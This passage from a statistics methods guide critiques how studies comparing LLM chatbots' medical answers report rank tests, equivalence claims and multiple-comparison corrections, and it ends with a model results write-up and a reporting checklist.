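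A paired test can check whether one rater scores systematically higher than another, but it does not measure agreement. *Non-Surgical Ear Rejuvenation Through Selective Neuromodulation with Onabotulinum and Abobotulinum Toxin-A* used the signed-rank test for this purpose with two reviewers, and measured agreement separately with weighted kappa and the ICC. By contrast, *Exploring the possibilities and limitations of customized large language model* (2025) concluded from non-significant signed-rank tests, one with p = 0.059, that two doctors' ratings were "essentially equivalent". The ratings varied too little to calculate an ICC, but the paper could easily have reported the percentage of identical ratings.

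The Ewing sarcoma study also shows why a paper should state its blocks and how it handles ties. With 12 questions as blocks and five chatbots, the Friedman statistic can't exceed 12 × 4 = 48. The reported value is 59.2, so the test must have counted each rater's scores as separate blocks. Claude's scores were all 3, and ChatGPT's average of 3.17 implies that only four of its 24 ratings were higher. The reported p-value of 0.046 for this pair matches the uncorrected normal approximation for four equal differences. The exact p-value is 0.125, so the data don't support the claim that ChatGPT scored significantly higher than Claude.

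### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim that two systems are equal, the researcher must decide before seeing the data on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. An *equivalence test* then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the difference is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins. For a signed-rank version, the researcher adds the margin to every difference for one test and subtracts it for the other.

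In the deep vein thrombosis study, the three surgeons' average accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and Claude (p = 0.085). Keles and colleagues rightly decline to call the chatbots equivalent. The Hodges-Lehmann difference was 0.17 points (95% interval 0 to 0.33). If they had chosen an equivalence margin of half a point in advance, that interval would have supported equivalence in average accuracy, at least as those surgeons judge it.

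Whether two systems count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections* (2023) treated differences of up to one point on a rating scale as irrelevant. With that margin, ChatGPT and Claude would also be equivalent in comprehensibility and unnecessary detail, although ChatGPT scored significantly higher on both. The 2023 study also used a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether one side is worse by more than the margin, so it does not establish the equality stated in its title.

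Equivalent averages can also hide serious errors. When asked whether smoking leads to deep vein thrombosis, Claude mostly discussed disease of the arteries, and the surgeons scored the answer 2, 1 and 3 for accuracy.

### Showing only the significant pairs

Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with reference answers written by experts. The answers covered 11 questions about each of five anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Two pharmacists agreed on scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and completeness. The main analysis has 18 pairwise comparisons (six pairs of sources on each of three criteria), but the table shows only the eight that were significant.

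The missing results include the comparison of accuracy between ChatGPT (average 4.76) and the expert answers (4.61), which a hospital deciding whether to use the chatbot would want most. Reporting only significant pairs also tends to exaggerate differences, because a pair is more likely to appear in the table if chance has widened the gap.

Readers can't check the correction either. On accuracy, two raw p-values of 0.002 become 0.003 after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which fits three comparisons; six would give about 0.006. On completeness, a raw value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, which three comparisons can't produce. A full list of p-values would show which comparisons the researchers corrected for.

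Khan and colleagues also conclude that answers about the four newer anticoagulants were "broadly comparable across sources" because few tests were significant, but each test used only 11 questions. For the completeness of answers about rivaroxaban, ChatGPT scored 5 every time and DeepSeek averaged 4.36, with an overall p-value of 0.071. The approximate 95% interval for the difference between these two systems is 0.1 to 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with a large difference.

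Ispir and colleagues also report only the significant pairs in their main table, but they give the rest in their supplement. Three or four systems form at most six pairs, so all of them usually fit in the main table.

### A model report

A report of the worked example could read:

> Eight raters each scored systems A, B and C once, from 0 to 100. We treated each rater as a block (*n* = 8, *k* = 3). No scores were missing, and no rater gave two systems the same score. The mean scores were 63.9 for A, 57.8 for B and 51.0 for C, and the mean ranks (1 = best) were 1.125, 2.000 and 2.875. The systems differed (Friedman χ² = 12.25, exact p = 0.0009, Kendall's W = 0.77). We compared all three pairs with exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests and applied Holm's correction across them, with a threshold of 0.05. A scored higher than B by 6.25 points (Hodges-Lehmann difference, 96% interval 1 to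 12; rank-biserial correlation 0.83; raw p = 0.039, adjusted p = 0.047). B scored higher than C by 7.25 points (1.5 to 11; 0.89; raw p = 0.023, adjusted p = 0.047). A scored higher than C by 12.25 points (8.5 to 18; 1.00; raw p = 0.008, adjusted p = 0.023). The intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. We used R 4.6.0 and calculated the exact Friedman p-value by listing all possible sets of rankings.

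Any report of this kind should state:

- the design, including the number of systems, raters and items, and who rated what
- the block, and any averaging before the ranking
- the number of missing scores and refusals, and how the analysis handled them
- the treatment of zeros and ties, and whether the p-values are exact
- the family of tests and the correction, with raw and adjusted p-values
- the results for every pair, significant or not
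- effect sizes with intervals, and the definition of each measure
- the software and its version
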